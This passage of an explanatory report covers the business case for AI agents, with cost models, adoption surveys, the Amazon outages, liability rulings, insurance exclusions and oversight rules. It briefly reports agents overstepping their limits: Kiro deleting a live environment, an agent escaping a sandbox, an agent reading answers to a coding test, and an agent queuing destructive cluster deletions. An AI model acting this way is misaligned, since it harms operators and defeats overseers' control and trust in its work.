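Suppose the courier refuses the delivery because the address is outside its area. Retrying won't help, so code runs the compensating actions in reverse order, voiding the label, cancelling the payment and releasing the lamp. Each of these actions can also fail, so each needs its own key. Because the message is sent last, the retailer hasn't promised anything yet. The sequence should be in code because an agent that improvises a repair can make the problem worse, as PocketOS's agent did when its credentials failed.

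Undoing every step leaves the records consistent, but the customer still has a broken lamp. The retailer may prefer to pause after step eight and give the case to a clerk, who can choose another courier. If nobody finds one before midnight, when the payment goes out, the retailer can fall back on compensation.

### The disputed outages at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a live system without human intervention. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Financial Times reporting cited in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, reports that this caused a 13-hour interruption to a tool for examining cloud costs in parts of mainland China. Employees also described an earlier outage involving Q Developer, another Amazon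 AI tool. The tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, who did not need the usual second person's approval, according to the Financial Times text quoted in Hacker News' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The company said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". It nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

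A second dispute followed in March 2026, after four serious incidents in one week on Amazon's shopping site. During one of them, customers could not check out or see prices for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the phrase before the meeting for which the document was written. Amazon answered that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

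The accounts of the new review rules conflict as well. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. NDTV, citing Business Insider, then described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical retail systems, under which engineers need two reviews and must document their changes before deployment. Amazon's denial and NDTV's account can both be true if the two-review rule covers every change, whether or not AI helped to write it.

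The dispute over blame for the December outage matters little for choosing controls. In both accounts, an engineer's tool had more access than it needed, and a narrower role or a second approval could have stopped the deletion. Neither account includes outage rates for changes made with and without AI, so they can't show whether AI tools make outages more frequent.

Jacobs reported that Amazon had a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. The company has since revised its guidelines to emphasise results for customers over how much AI engineers use, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*. Bishop does not attribute the change to the outages.

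### Maturity

Canary releases, tracing, circuit breakers, checkpoints and idempotent retries are established software practice, and commercial products offer them as options. A company still has to connect them to its agent, write the compensating actions and pay for the audits. A TechRadar article argues that many agent frameworks are designed with little thought for failures partway through a task, though its writer's company has an interest in that conclusion.

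Detectors for silent failures are research prototypes. Until they improve, companies depend on checking records against each other and on people reading what the agent actually produced.

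## Why companies deploy agents that still make mistakes

Testing, monitoring and access limits reduce an agent's mistakes but don't eliminate them. A company can still benefit from using the agent, because the people or older software that would otherwise do the work also cost money and make mistakes. It can decide by comparing the total cost of each option, including checking the work and losses from errors.

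### Agent, clerks and older software at the refund desk

A month's total cost is roughly:

total cost = N × (c + r + p × L) + q × R

N is the number of requests, c is the running cost per request, and r is the average review cost per request. Ordinary mistakes occur in a share p of requests and cost L each. Rare, large mistakes happen q times a month on average and cost R each.

The numbers in this example are invented. The retailer receives 10,000 requests a month, and handling one costs $0.80 with the agent and $5 with clerks. The agent gets 2% wrong, a higher rate than in earlier examples, and the clerks get 1% wrong. Each of these mistakes costs $60. In both cases the retailer audits 10% of requests at $2 each, which averages $0.20 per request. About once a month the agent also pays a refund that is $20,000 too high. Clerks don't make that mistake, because the retailer requires a second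 signature on their large payments.

| Monthly cost | Clerks | Agent | Agent with 1.5% errors | Agent with a $200 cap per refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $50,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Audits | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Ordinary mistakes | $6,000 | $12,000 | $9,000 | $12,000 |
| Rare mistake | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $200 at most |
| Total | $58,000 | $42,000 | $39,000 | $22,200 |

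The retailer's agent makes twice as many mistakes as the clerks and loses an extra $20,000 a month, but it is still $16,000 cheaper. Improving its accuracy from 98% to 98.5% saves another $3,000. The cap saves $19,800, which is more than eliminating all of the agent's ordinary mistakes would save.

Older software can also be a serious alternative to an agent. Suppose a web form with fixed rules could settle 40% of requests at almost no cost, and clerks would handle the rest, both with a 1% error rate. The total cost would be $38,000, which is cheaper than the agent without a cap but not cheaper than the agent with one.

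If 200 legitimate requests a month are for more than $200, clerks have to handle them at an extra $4.20 each, so the cap costs the retailer $840 a month. The cap also doesn't prevent large losses from many small refunds. If an agent paid 333 unfounded $60 claims overnight, the retailer would lose about $20,000 without any refund exceeding the cap. The $25,000 daily limit might not stop this either, depending on how much of it genuine refunds had already used, so the retailer would also need an hourly limit.

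Without a cap, whether the agent is cheaper than the clerks depends on how often it makes the $20,000 mistake, which the retailer can hardly estimate. If the mistake happened twice a month instead of once, the agent would cost $62,000, more than the clerks. Three months without such a mistake would only show, at 95% confidence, that the average is below about one a month, and showing that it is below one a year would take three years without one. The cap removes the need for this estimate.

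With the cap in place, the agent could get almost 8% of requests wrong before it cost as much as the clerks. That supports using the agent, but it is also a reason to be cautious about the formula, because L includes only what the retailer loses. If the agent rejects a valid claim, the customer loses $60 too, and the retailer may never learn of the mistake.

### Savings that may not arrive

The $50,000 for clerks is a saving only if the retailer stops paying it or gives the clerks other useful work. If every clerk stays on the payroll with nothing else to do, the retailer pays both that $50,000 and the agent's $22,200. To break even, it has to stop paying for or reassign at least 28% of the clerks' time.

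The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer-service leaders in October 2025 and found that only 20% had reduced staffing because of AI. Most reported serving more customers with a steady headcount. Savings are rarer across whole organisations. Gartner research reported in ITPro's *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’* found that just 3% had achieved the cost savings they wanted through productivity gains. Only 21% of the time that AI freed went into more innovative work, although the rest was not necessarily wasted.

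Running costs may also rise. In a separate forecast, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved customer-service request, which is more than many offshore workers cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive, subsidised prices to end, and requests to become more complex and use more tokens. At $3 a request, the capped refund agent would cost $44,200 a month. That is still cheaper than using clerks at $5 a request, but clerks at $3 would cost only $38,000 a month.

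This is a forecast, but some companies have already had to limit their spending. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* reports that Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months and then capped monthly spending per employee. Uber's chief operating officer acknowledged that it was hard to connect the spending to measurable improvements.

The cost comparison favours agents more where human labour is expensive. Teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed described running costs as negligible next to the pay of medical professionals or senior engineers, so they chose the most powerful models they could get. But errors in expert work also tend to cost more than a $60 lamp, so low running costs alone don't justify deploying an agent.

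The table also omits the cost of building the agent. If development and testing cost $180,000, the capped agent would take five months to pay that back, and the uncapped agent would take more than eleven.

### How many companies have agents in production

Adoption figures range from under 20% to 96%, mainly because surveys count different things. The most useful business survey for this purpose separates experiments from wider use. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey, analysed answers from 1,719 people in May and June 2026:

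| Most advanced use of agents | Organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | Smaller organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling in at least one business function | 40% | 22% |
| Piloting | 17% | 18% |
| Experimenting | 16% | 19% |
| No use of agents | 27% | 41% |

Scaling is the category closest to production. The share of large organisations in it rose from 27% a year earlier, while the share of smaller ones barely changed. The 40% figure overstates how far agents have spread inside companies, since no more than 12% of all respondents reported scaling them in any one function, such as IT or human resources.

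Deloitte, another consulting firm, found a lower figure for a stricter category. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the firm surveyed 501 senior leaders in the United States between April and June 2026. Of their organisations, 15% had reached full production with several agents working together, 43% were expanding their use of agents, and 42% were testing small numbers of them.

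Official statistics count any use of AI, so the share of companies using agents must be lower than the figures they report. Between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), puts the share at 18%, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Two-thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks. The Census figures are nationally representative, whereas consulting firms mostly survey people at companies large enough to hire them.

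Companies that sell tools for building agents publish much higher adoption figures. OutSystems' *Agentic AI Goes Mainstream in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that 96% of the organisations it surveyed use agents "in some capacity", a phrase that could cover a single experiment. CrewAI's *Agentic AI Reaches Tipping Point* (2026) reports that 65% of large enterprises already use agents, yet 81% have fully adopted or are scaling them. Those two figures are hard to reconcile, and neither is a good measure of production use.

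### Why companies choose agents

Companies mostly deploy agents to speed up work, and rarely to reduce mistakes. When Pan and colleagues asked practitioners why they had built their agents, 80% of 66 respondents named higher productivity, 72% named fewer hours of human work, and only 12% named risk mitigation. The researchers suggest that time savings are easy to measure, while lower risk takes much longer to demonstrate.

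Among respondents who had evaluated an alternative, 83% preferred the agent to other software or to people. But most respondents had not evaluated one, and the survey left out abandoned agents, so this is weaker support than it appears.

Better models are part of the explanation. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Such access is now routine there, and Anthropic says it has made developers more productive. Anthropic, which sells agents, argues that companies now lose more by not deploying them, because agents can do work that once took a person or a team. It says this heavily favours adoption as long as the products can be made safe, but it gives no figure for the loss.

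Better models lower p but can raise R, because a more capable agent can make good use of wider access and can also do more damage with it when it goes wrong. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to complete a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic later described an agent that tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of its computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The auto mode classifier, a check outside the model, flagged the commands before they ran and prevented the loss.

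Large organisations expanded their use of agents in the past year, while smaller ones did not. Both can buy the same models, so model quality can't explain the difference. A large company spreads the cost of integration and testing over more requests, which may explain some of it.

Easy verification helps explain the popularity of coding agents, which 31% of the large organisations in McKinsey's survey are scaling. Tests can check a code change in minutes, so both r and the number of mistakes that reach customers stay low. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although these users may already have been more productive. But easy verification can't be the only reason companies deploy agents, because knowledge management is also among the three functions where respondents most often report scaling them, and its answers rarely have an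 automatic test. An employee who gets a poor summary of an internal document can usually open the document, so many of these errors do little harm even without an automatic check.

A company can keep its losses small by giving an agent unimportant work, but it then has little to gain. Deloitte found that many organisations with agents in full production used them for work with low risk and low returns. The refund cap works better because it limits the damage while leaving most of the useful work with the agent.

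When staff are scarce, work may not get done on time without an agent. Pan and colleagues interviewed teams whose agents took minutes to respond but were still ten times faster than people. This speed mattered most when there were staff shortages and the automated task was secondary to an employee's main job. The formula should therefore include the cost of delay in the cost of using people. If the retailer's clerks had a three-week backlog, angry customers and disputed card payments could easily cost more than the agent's extra errors. Because this evidence comes from interviews, it shows that shortages motivate some deployments but not how many.

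Competitive pressure is harder to measure. ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* lists it, along with employee excitement and fear of being left behind, among the reasons companies first approved AI tools. Spending plans fit that account. Only 3% of organisations in the Gartner research had achieved their desired savings, but 85% planned to spend more in the coming year. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents attributed some effect on operating profit to AI, about the same share as in 2025, and 60% expected their organisation to invest more. Companies may be following their competitors or reasonably expecting returns to come later, and the surveys don't show how much each explanation contributes.

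### Are agents' error rates comparable to people's?

An agent can be worth using even if it is less accurate than people, as the refund example shows. Some evidence suggests that agents or their automatic checks can be more accurate than people, but that evidence covers only narrow tasks. In Anthropic's experiment, the auto mode classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did. That result concerns who should approve an agent's actions and doesn't compare an agent with a programmer or clerk doing the same job.

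Companies can make that comparison by running agents in shadow mode, but few have published the results. The claim that agents make no more mistakes than people is therefore mostly untested for ordinary business work, and some companies that acted on a similar belief later changed their plans.

### Decisions that stayed with people

Several well-documented deployments avoid relying on that claim by having the agent prepare a decision that a person makes.

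DBS, a bank in Singapore, uses agents to draft credit memos, in which relationship managers ask the bank to approve loans. DBS says as many as 70 agents produce a draft, which a credit manager reviews before making the final decision. finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers* reports that the bank expanded the system in August 2026 from a pilot with 150 employees to 1,500. Credit memos and related work can take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time, and DBS aims to cut that by at least 30%. For a manager at the upper end, this would free about 12% of the working week. DBS has not yet shown that the system meets this target.

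Duke Energy, an American utility, uses agents to study new connections to its electricity grid. The agents run simulations in parallel and check the results against regulatory standards. Latitude Media reports that the process now takes hours instead of months. According to Lorica, engineers review the results and make the decisions. Lorica also warns that most published results on agents come from vendors or from the companies using them. Duke developed its tool with AWS, which sells such systems.

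One healthcare team interviewed by Pan and colleagues uses an agent to prepare and obtain insurance approvals that clinicians would otherwise pursue themselves. Experts review only the doubtful cases and a random sample of the others, so people still decide the cases the agent is most likely to get wrong.

At DBS and Duke, a mistake in a draft takes a few minutes to correct if the reviewer notices it. If the reviewer misses it, DBS may make a bad loan, so keeping errors minor depends on reviewers reading the drafts critically. A company that counts the time saved on writing should also count the time spent on careful review. If DBS's credit managers had to recheck every figure against the original documents, they would lose much of the time saved.

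### Companies that restored human staff

Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs in July 2025 after introducing a voice bot that it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and said call volumes were rising and staff were working overtime. On 21 August the bank restored the jobs and admitted that its assessment had not adequately considered all relevant business considerations, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*. If the union was right, the bank had misjudged how many requests still needed a person, which was the simplest part of the calculation.

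After relying heavily on a chatbot and pausing hiring, the payments company Klarna began recruiting customer-service staff again in 2025. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* reports that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the cost-cutting had gone too far. Klarna kept AI for routine questions and gave people the more complicated ones. Later that year, Siemiatkowski said that the AI agent did the work of 853 full-time employees and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive. These are Klarna's own figures and don't include an error rate. Still, the case is better evidence against replacing nearly all staff than against using agents.

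News coverage often adds Ford to the list because AI quality-control tools fell short and the carmaker then hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years. Ford has not said that it dismissed all of them because of AI, so this is a weaker example of a reversal.

A survey of about 2,000 American hiring managers by Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns money when companies hire, suggests that organisations fairly often cut a role because of AI and then rehire for it. The headline figure is 32%, but press reports differ on what it measures. IBTimes UK's later article describes it as the share of all the managers surveyed whose organisation had done this. The opening of its earlier article describes it as the share of only those managers who had cut a job, which would make such reversals less common overall.

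Among managers whose organisations had rehired, 40% said that AI could not replace an employee's knowledge of the institution, and 38% said that the work needed more human oversight or quality control than expected. The second group had in effect underestimated r. If every refund needed a $2 check instead of one in ten, review at the refund desk would cost $20,000 a month, and the capped agent would lose half of its $35,800 advantage over the clerks.

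### Cancelled projects and pilots that go no further

Gartner predicts that companies will cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware Italia's *Perché i progetti con gli agenti IA falliscono*. Gartner analyst Anushree Verma cites unclear business value, rising costs and inadequate risk controls as the reasons.

Pilots are a poor guide to these costs. Jeremy Ung, technology chief of the software company BlackLine, says in the same article that pilots often run on clean data under constant human supervision. In live work, exceptions multiply and users behave unpredictably. In a pilot at the refund desk, a clerk might correct the agent all day without anyone recording that time as a cost of the agent.

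Lorica reports that the energy research company Wood Mackenzie found that 88% of its own AI trials had never reached widespread deployment, and responded by building a shared platform for its teams. Many of those trials may have failed for ordinary reasons, such as being unable to connect to the company's systems, and stopping a bad project early is often the right decision. In IT-Online's *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (2026), Gartner estimates that an AI use case has a one-in-five chance of succeeding. Yet only 31% of the 2,002 technology executives it surveyed had rules for when a pilot should not proceed, and 17% had rules for abandoning low-value systems already in production.

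A retailer could write such rules before the pilot starts. For example, it could decide to stop the pilot if the full cost per request, including clerks' corrections, stays above $4 for two months. A team that has spent half a year on the project will find it harder to dismiss a limit that was set in advance.

### Holding back autonomy

Some companies keep their agents but have become less willing to let them act alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already let some changes go live on automated checks alone or were building towards it. In August the figure was 56%, with 32% allowing it for specific low-risk agents or changes and 24% working on it. The share expecting to keep human approval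 for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

Such a large change in one month is probably not all real. The two surveys reached different, self-selected groups of readers, and the August one had only 140 respondents. A similar drop among final purchasing decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, makes a different mix of job roles a less likely explanation, but the two surveys reached different decision-makers too. The August survey also gives a good reason for caution. Among respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% said that in the previous 12 months an agent or other language-model feature had passed its tests and then caused a failure that customers saw.

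These answers don't necessarily conflict with the rise in write access that Amplify Partners found, because most of the teams in that survey let agents write only with a person involved. A company can give an agent more tools while becoming stricter about which ones it may use on its own.

A developer may also decide not to release a model, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it judged that Claude Mythos Preview could cause too much damage. Anthropic expected broader release of similarly capable models to become appropriate once defenders had strengthened critical systems and safeguards had matured, but it accepted that some risk would always remain. This is consistent with its argument for adoption, which applies only when someone can limit the damage.

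The retailer could face a small version of the same choice if its payment provider offered no way to cap refunds. Until it found a way to cap them, the agent could assess each claim and propose an amount, and clerks could make the payments.

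## Who pays when an agent causes a loss

If the refund agent rejects a customer's valid $60 claim, the customer can seek the money from the retailer. The retailer may recover some of its loss from the company that sold it the agent, and that company may have a claim against the model's developer. An insurer may reimburse any of the three companies. In practice, the customer or the retailer bears much of the loss.

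### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal describes how the airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking, but linked to a page with the opposite policy. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied for the discount within a week. He got no refund, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

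Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page, and that the terms of its tariff protected it.

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and made negligently, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. He rejected the tariff defence because Air Canada had not supplied the relevant text.

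He awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The damages should have been C$670.88 by the decision's own figures, but two addition errors each lowered them by C$10.

The Air Canada ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. It comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind courts, and a company that could show a clear contract might do better. The tribunal asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, which another company may be able to prove. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A retailer with records of its tests and audits would have more evidence, though it could still lose.

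### Later cases about what agents do

Moffatt's case concerned a statement, but agents can also make contracts. American law on electronic signatures already allows a contract to be valid even if software made it without anyone reviewing it. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, points out that the software's action must be "legally attributable" to the person it binds, and that courts can decide when it is. A retailer whose agent orders 600 lamps instead of 60 therefore can't escape the contract merely because software placed the order, but it may be able to argue that the supplier should have noticed the mistake.

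California's Assembly Bill 316 bars a company that developed or used an AI system from avoiding liability by blaming the technology, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026). The company can still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury or that others share the responsibility.

A claimant may also be able to sue the vendor directly. PYMNTS reports that a court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. That decision does not establish that Workday is liable.

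The most prominent case about an agent's actions is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop for its user. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) describes the dispute as being over unauthorised purchases. According to Patel, a lawyer, a federal court issued a preliminary injunction in March 2026, holding that a user's permission did not override the merchant's ban. Goryachev reports that an appeals court cancelled the injunction on 4 August and sent the case back. The dispute is mainly about whether the agent may access the merchant's site, so even a final judgment might not settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong item.

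None of these decisions awards damages for an agent's mistaken action. Frankfurt Kurnit, another law firm, considers the question of who pays unsettled in the United States and expects courts to ask which person or company was best placed to prevent the harm. Forkast argues that, without settled law, payment companies are limiting what each agent can spend and where. Such limits reduce the loss but don't determine who bears what remains.

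### What a vendor's contract passes back

The Australian firm Astris Law warns that a vendor's terms do not bind the retailer's customers or a regulator. Those terms also usually shift the risk of the agent's outputs onto the company that deploys it. The retailer therefore has to pay a customer whose claim succeeds, and then see what it can recover from the vendor under their contract.

Three kinds of clause matter most. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover certain claims by outsiders, such as a claim that the software infringes a copyright. An *exclusion* removes the vendor's liability for some losses, often including lost profits. A *liability cap* sets the most the vendor will pay for the rest. Goryachev cites an insurance-industry report that standard vendor contracts set this cap at 12 months of fees. A blog's summary of a report is weak evidence of what is typical, but the effect of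 such a cap is easy to calculate.

The refund agent costs $8,000 a month to run. If all of that went to one vendor, the cap on the vendor's liability would be $96,000. If the agent then leaked customer data and caused $500,000 in claims, the retailer would pay at least $404,000, and the full amount if it could not show that the vendor was at fault. If the contract also required the retailer to review the agent's decisions, the vendor could cite every decision the retailer had not reviewed.

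Caps can leave the vendor exposed too. Suppose it has 100 such customers and spends a quarter of its fees on a model, under a contract with the same kind of cap. If a faulty model update harmed all 100, they could claim up to $9.6 million from the vendor, but the vendor could recover at most $2.4 million from the model's developer. A small vendor might go bankrupt before paying them, so its finances matter as much as its cap.

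### Paying per resolved case

Some vendors charge for each case the agent resolves, instead of for each message or month. This moves the risk of unfinished cases to the vendor, but the retailer still bears the risk that the agent will finish a case wrongly.

Suppose the vendor charges $1 per resolved request, and the agent resolves 8,000 of the month's 10,000 requests. If 2% of the resolved requests are undeserved $60 refunds, the retailer loses $9,600. Even if the vendor returned its fee for all 160 refunds, the retailer would get back only $160.

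The contract also has to define "resolved". Vendors may count a case as resolved if the customer does not write again within a few days. But a customer who received an undeserved refund has no reason to write again, and one whose valid claim the agent rejected may give up. The vendor earns nothing when the agent calls in a clerk, so this pricing gives it a reason to build an agent that settles doubtful cases alone.

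The retailer could ask for a stronger term, such as $60 back for every mistake above an agreed 1% error rate. In this example the vendor would owe $4,800. Both sides would then need to trust the audit that counts the mistakes.

### Why ordinary insurers are excluding AI

Business insurance policies written before generative AI rarely mention it, so they may cover losses it causes simply because they don't exclude them. Insurers call this *silent* coverage, and many are now ending it.

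In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording, published three generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance. According to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. A second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to a company's products and completed work. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition of generative AI covers any system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". That would include nearly every agent.

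These exclusions barely affect the retailer's cover for refund mistakes, because general liability insurance does not normally pay for a purely financial mistake such as a $20,000 overpayment. The retailer could lose cover if the agent gave a customer dangerous advice about wiring a lamp or defamed someone in a message.

Exclusions in professional liability policies could leave a company paying for more of its losses itself. National Law Review describes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". Read literally, it might exclude an ordinary claim because a supplier's employee had used a chatbot. Courts interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer, so they may not always enforce such a broad clause.

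Insurers have several reasons to exclude AI from coverage. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* notes that lawsuits over AI are increasing. Insurers also have few past claims to base prices on. And because many customers use the same few models, one fault could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas fires in different warehouses are mostly independent.

Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO wording. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally argues that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it. She also says that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company wants to supply insurers with evidence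 for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in the problem.

### Insurance written for agents

A few insurers sell the cover that others are withdrawing. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* offers up to $25 million in total per customer and up to $5 million per model. It covers claims over an agent's incorrect decisions and its failure to escalate. In one of Armilla's examples, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that does not exist, and shoppers bring a class action. The insurer pays the settlement and agreed legal costs above a deductible, which is the part of each loss the retailer bears.

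Armilla's underwriters set the price after a technical review of each system, so there is no standard premium to compare. Its cover for agent mistakes is for claims other people make against the policyholder. If a retailer's agent overpays a refund by $20,000, nobody sues the retailer, so that cover would probably not apply.

Cowbell, another insurer, plans to cover some losses of this kind. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that its policy for small and medium-sized American businesses will be available from 1 January 2027. The policy could pay for misdirected transactions, runaway usage charges and claims by others, including when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval.

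Insurance with larger limits is scarce. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. In the same article, the head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. A $50 million limit would be ample for most businesses that use an agent to handle refunds, but too small for a model developer facing claims from thousands of those businesses.

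For the retailer, the possible losses would fall roughly as follows:

| Loss | Who bears it first | Who else might pay |
|---|---|---|
| An undeserved $60 refund | Retailer | Usually nobody, because it is below any likely deductible |
| A $20,000 overpayment | Retailer | The vendor if it was at fault, or an insurer that covers the retailer's own losses |
| Promises of refunds the retailer does not offer | Customers, until they claim | The retailer, then an AI liability insurer |
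| A valid $60 claim that the agent rejects | Customer | The retailer, if the customer persists |

Insurance is therefore most useful against the rare, large mistake in the cost formula. The ordinary mistakes remain a running cost.

### AIUC-1 certification

An insurer needs a way to tell careful companies from careless ones. In 2025, the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certification for agents, and it ties the price and availability of its insurance to the results of the certification audit, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

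According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard has more than 50 controls, covering risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions. An accredited auditor collects evidence and writes a report once a year, and AIUC runs technical tests on the agent every quarter.

The voice-agent company ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and that its certification makes insurance available for agents its customers deploy (ElevenLabs). The number of tests reflects effort, but not how often the agents failed or how serious the failures were. The platform's results also may not apply to a retailer that adds its own refund tool and policy.

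Zeltser warns that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. The vendor also chooses the auditor, who may want to be hired again. He advises buyers to check the model version and tools in the report and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

His most serious concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders answer that losses on certified agents would hurt their own insurance business.

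AIUC's incentive to test carefully depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes an arrangement in which AIUC sets prices and earns commission while a separate insurer pays the claims. AIUC still has a reason to test carefully, because it may earn extra commission when losses are low, and an insurer that lost money could end the partnership. But that reason is weaker than it would be if AIUC paid the claims itself. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it has its own stake in how buyers judge certificates.

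### Legal duties to keep people involved

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, regardless of who would pay for a mistake. These include systems used for hiring, credit scoring and pricing health insurance. Article 14 requires developers to design them so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires the companies using them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

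The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for the uses named here, so a company needs to check the current consolidated text for its deadline. A refund desk would normally fall outside the high-risk category.

American rules vary by state and field. Washington and Iowa regulate how health insurers use AI to deny treatment requests. Washington's Senate Bill 5395 requires insurers to disclose the credentials of the clinician who oversaw a denial and to report each year what share of their denials were AI-assisted, according to National Law Review. In Australia, a Privacy Act requirement to be transparent about automated decisions takes effect in December 2026, according to Astris Law.

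Naming a reviewer gives a patient someone to hold responsible, but it does not ensure that the reviewer notices mistakes, as the experiments on approval fatigue showed.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has set the terms for permission, limits, review and liability together for one medical use of AI. An AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. State and federal law do not technically allow this, but Utah waived its rules and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

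In October 2025, Doctronic and the state signed the Utah Department of Commerce's 12-month *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Doctronic's system may renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only for drugs on an approved list. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. It first verifies the patient's identity, reads a photo of the label or bottle and looks for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and passes complicated cases to a physician.

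The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The state later tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions and the state's approval before it can advance. This is sensible, because 250 successful renewals of blood-pressure tablets are poor evidence about antidepressants. Even 250 cases without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.2%. The state also removed the drugs butalbital and flecainide from the list.

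TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the escalations too cautious.

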